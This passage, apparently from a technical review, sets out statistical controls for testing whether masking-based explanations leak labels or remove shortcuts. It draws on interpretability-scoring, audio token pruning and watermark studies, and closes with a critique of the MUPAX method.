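The third test is to train a new classifier on only the masks, as strings of ones and zeros with no pixel values. If it classifies new cases better than chance, the choice of which parts to keep contains information about the class. Rong and colleagues showed that masks can leak the class this way. This leakage matters most for predictors trained on masked inputs.

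The true-label mask in the two-cue example passes this test. It keeps $B$ equally often for both labels, so the masks alone predict the label no better than chance. Recovering the label requires both the mask and the kept value. By contrast, the selector that keeps $A$ when $A$ is 1, and $B$ otherwise, produces masks that predict the label 80% of the time.

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) ran a similar test on another kind of explanation. In automated interpretability, a language model describes what a feature inside a neural network responds to, and another model scores the description. In one common format, the scorer reads short texts with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the description. Chen measured how well a scorer could do this without reading the description.

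In stored data for 500 features of the language model GPT-2, texts that activated a feature had 1.9 marks on average, while texts that did not had 3.6. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the non-activating texts, reached 96.9% accuracy averaged over the two kinds of text. The language models that read the descriptions reached 83.8%.

Chen also gives a limit for such rules. If $\text{TV}$ is the largest difference between the two classes in the probability of any set of mark patterns, then the best average accuracy from the marks alone is

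$$\tfrac12(1 + \text{TV}).$$

The formula also applies to masks. $\text{TV}$ is 0 for the true-label mask in the two-cue example and 0.6 for the coded one, which gives the 50% and 80% above.

A shortcut can be available without the scorer using it. When Chen gave both kinds of text the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to 49.9%, but a Llama scorer's accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. Similarly, a mask-only classifier shows what a predictor could have learned from the masks, but testing whether it did requires equalizing them.

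### Shuffled and blank explanations

Chen's other controls change the description but not the texts. In a second format, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature responds to each word. On texts cut at random positions, the predictions of Jev, a commercial decision model, had a correlation of 0.331 with the true responses with the right description. With shuffled descriptions, the correlation was 0.013.

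A test that blanks the description is harder to interpret. Chen trained a small model on descriptions and texts together, and it scored 0.526. With the description left blank only at test time, it kept just 12% of that score. The same model trained with blank descriptions from the start scored 0.438, or 83% of the original score, so the texts alone were enough for most of its performance. The score in the first test was so low partly because the model's training had included no blank descriptions.

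Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a description only if

$$\text{score(real)} > S \quad\text{and}\quad \text{score(shuffled)} \le S,$$

where $S$ is the best score that any of a chosen set of rules gets without the description. For masks, $S$ would be the accuracy of the mask-only classifier, and shuffling would mean applying each mask to a different input. It would help to shuffle in two ways. Swapping masks between inputs of the same class preserves any class information in their shape, while swapping them across all inputs destroys it. If accuracy survives only the first kind of swap, the predictor is probably reading the shape.

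Chen found that the level of a score on these data is weak evidence about the description, but did not find that published feature rankings were wrong.

### Score the kept parts with an independent predictor

A predictor trained on random masks, as in EVAL-X, can't have learned a particular selector's code. In the two-cue example, the coded selector scores 80% with its own predictor and 70% with an independent one. The true-label mask scores 92% with both, because an independent predictor also follows whichever cue it receives.

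A low score with an independent predictor is therefore more informative than a high one. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations designed to encode the model's prediction. One version used only the model's predictions and picked words by how strongly they are associated with the predicted label. On movie reviews, ten such words gave an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%, above the cutoff for detecting encoding. A second version combined several models that approximated the evaluator, and its accuracy exceeded the cutoff with 50 or more words.

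An independent predictor accepts the words in the first version because they are real evidence about reviews in general. They may not be the words that decide this particular review, or the ones the model used.

### Match the controls, and test what was discarded

A mask changes how much input remains, where the gaps are and what kind of content is left. A random mask of the same size controls only for the amount. In *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*, Park, Li and Qiu (2026) used better controls for models that process speech. These models receive a recording as a long series of tokens, each covering a fraction of a second. Their method predicts how much attention the model will give each token and keeps the tokens with the highest predictions.

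To test whether Voxtral needs these tokens, the researchers deleted them while it transcribed 100 clips, and separately deleted the same number of other tokens. The table shows how many percentage points more the word error rate rose when they deleted the top-ranked tokens than when they deleted the others.

| Compared with deleting | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | 35% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 51 | 74 | 66 |
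| The lowest-ranked tokens | 54 | 85 | 91 |
| The loudest tokens | 46 | 63 | 54 |
| The least predictable tokens | 39 | 26 | 1 |
| Others with matching positions | 42 | 75 | 86 |
| Others with matching loudness | 53 | 78 | 88 |

The control matched for loudness is more informative than the one that deletes the loudest tokens. Loud tokens are mostly speech, so deleting them removes needed words. The matched set has a similar loudness profile but excludes the top-ranked tokens, so the remaining difference is hard to attribute to loudness. The figure of 1 shows a limit of the test, because by then both deletions had pushed error rates above 92%, leaving little to compare.

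They also tried a ranking based on a different measure of attention. On another model, Phi-4, deleting the top tokens in this ranking did less damage than deleting the bottom ones. Yet when they pruned by the two attention measures themselves on a third model, accuracy differed by at most three points. These results come from different models, but they suggest that two methods can give similar masked accuracy even when they differ greatly in whether the model needs the parts they keep.

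The same paper reports a gain over the full input. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answered questions about 20-minute recordings stitched together from reading passages. It got 73.0% right with the full audio and 78.7% with 35% of the tokens. The method never used the correct answers. In a related test with 100 questions, the full audio scored 71%. With a quarter of the tokens, the method's first stage scored 74%, evenly merging neighboring tokens scored 48%, and cutting the recording short scored 44%. A shorter input alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The most likely cause is the removal of distracting content, although 20 minutes is also close to the longest recording this model can handle.

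Another test is to run the model on the discarded part. If the mask kept the important evidence, the model should do little better than guessing. Stalder and colleagues build this into training by penalizing the network that produces the mask when the classifier is confident about what the mask removed.

In the two-cue example, the discarded cue scores 60% when the mask always discards $B$. With the true-label mask, the discarded cue scores 48%, slightly worse than guessing, because the mask discards evidence for the wrong answer. Predicted-label masks from an accurate model can have the same effect, so a below-chance score alone doesn't prove leakage. If the kept and discarded parts both score almost as well as the whole, either the input is redundant or the shape of the mask reveals the class.

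### Fix the settings on other data and compare case by case

Researchers should choose the mask size, threshold and filler before they use the test set, then run a paired test that counts how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong. In the audio study, Park and colleagues set the number of tokens without using the correct answers. They compared the model's output on pruned audio with its output on full audio, and required the difference to stay within a fixed limit on two separate sets of clips.

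Their gain on the stitched recordings is 17 more correct answers out of 300. By McNemar's test, this would be statistically significant if pruning changed no more than 75 answers.

Results found by searching through data are also worth repeating on new data. Chen found a rule that classified the marked texts with 90.5% accuracy without knowing the number of marks in advance. Chen then tested it on 500 new features without changing the rule, and it scored 90.2%. New data can rule out tuning and chance as explanations, but not label leakage, because a true-label mask leaks the label just as much on new data.

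### Plant a shortcut and then break it

To test whether masking removes shortcuts, one can train a model on data with an added cue that predicts the label. One can then compare the model's accuracy on masked and unmasked inputs, once with the cue as it was in training and once with the cue randomized.

In the two-cue example, suppose again that $B$ agrees with the label 95% of the time in training and $A$ does 80% of the time. The model follows $B$ when it has both cues. When it has only one, it follows that one.

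| | Whole input | B removed | True-label mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| B as in training | 95% | 80% | 99% |
| B random | 50% | 80% | 90% |

Removing $B$ raises accuracy only in the second row. The true-label mask raises it in both rows, because it hides $B$ only where $B$ is wrong. A predicted-label mask keeps $B$ and changes nothing. Comparing the two rows is therefore more informative than looking at either one alone.

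The planted cue must be chosen carefully. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that all the attribution methods it examined scored a watermark's region substantially higher when the watermark was present, regardless of how the network had been trained. The methods seem to respond largely to local brightness and sharp edges. Inverting the images' color encoding left the networks' accuracy about the same, but the attribution methods no longer behaved consistently.

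A mask might keep or remove a watermark because of how it looks. A second network, trained on images in which the watermark is unrelated to the label, provides a control. For MUPAX, the test should plant both a white and a black watermark, because its scores are proportional to pixel values. Success with a planted watermark wouldn't show that the method can find subtler shortcuts in natural data.

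### Give the full-input model the same resources

A masking method may add a second network, further training or many additional runs of the model. For a system trained with masks, the fair comparison is a system with the same components and training that receives the whole input. For a frozen model, the comparison should use the same number of runs in another way, such as averaging the model's answers over randomly masked copies of the input.

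The audio study also ran the model on each minute of the stitched recordings separately and combined the answers, which took 20 runs and discarded nothing. Accuracy on the 20-minute recordings was 70.0%, compared with 78.7% for the pruned audio in a single run.

If the better-equipped full-input model matches the masked one, discarding input wasn't necessary for the gain, although the masks may still be faithful explanations. If it scores lower, poor training could still be the reason.

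### From results to causes

| Pattern of results | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The gain disappears without the label, and answers follow a mask made for a wrong class | Label leakage |
| The masks alone predict the class, and an independent predictor loses the gain | The shape of the mask |
| Accuracy falls on familiar data and rises when a cue stops working | Removal of a shortcut |
| Label-free masks help on familiar data, and matched random masks don't | Removal of distracting content |
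| Random masks of the same size help just as much | Shorter input or the filler |
| The gain disappears on new data, or masking spoils about as many answers as it corrects | Tuning or chance |
| A full-input model with equal resources does as well | Additional capacity or computation |
| Part of the gain survives without the label | Leakage and a real repair |
| True-label masks help everywhere, and label-free masks help only on shifted data | Leakage and removal of a shortcut |
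| The masks alone predict the class, but an independent predictor also gains from label-free masks | Useful content whose outline shows the class |

When random masks help as much, changing the filler can separate the two possible causes. The gain should remain if it comes from a shorter input, but probably won't if it comes from the model's response to black squares.

### Applying the tests to MUPAX

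The results Dentamaro and colleagues report for MUPAX fit label leakage best, since the masks depend on the correct answer and the test data aren't shifted. But they don't report results for masks made without the label or for masks aimed at a wrong class, which would settle whether leakage is the cause.

For cats and dogs, both tests would need little extra computation, because MUPAX already records the network's error on every masked copy. Averaging the fifth of those copies with the highest errors gives the mask for the wrong class, which for misclassified pictures is also the predicted-label mask. Only the final classification would need to be rerun. If leakage is the cause, F1 with predicted-label masks should return to about 0.93. If it stayed at 0.95, the gain could be explained without leakage.

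Dentamaro and colleagues also omit the other controls. They don't test random masks matched to MUPAX's, and for the classification tasks nobody could build such masks from the published results, because the paper doesn't report how much of the input MUPAX keeps. They describe a test that deletes the most important features and measures the damage, but give no figures for it. Their explanation about spurious correlations is untested because they neither plant a shortcut nor test on shifted data. They also don't compare MUPAX with an average of the network's outputs over the same masked copies. Classifying from the masks alone, or with an independent predictor, is less urgent because the network is frozen.

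The landmark task is different because the mask could reveal the landmark's position. To test this, one could use the center of the kept region as a guess and measure its distance from the radiologist's mark. The Grad-CAM crops are almost the same size as MUPAX's (40% of the image versus 42%), but they may leave out the landmark, so a fairer control would keep a random 42% that always includes the area around the network's first prediction.

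With the lung scans, leakage may have combined with a shift toward one class caused by the zeroed blocks, and the test set may have been very small. Recomputing the masks without the label would not be enough to separate these causes. One would also need to count the corrected and spoiled answers in each class, and to test random masks that zero the same share of blocks.
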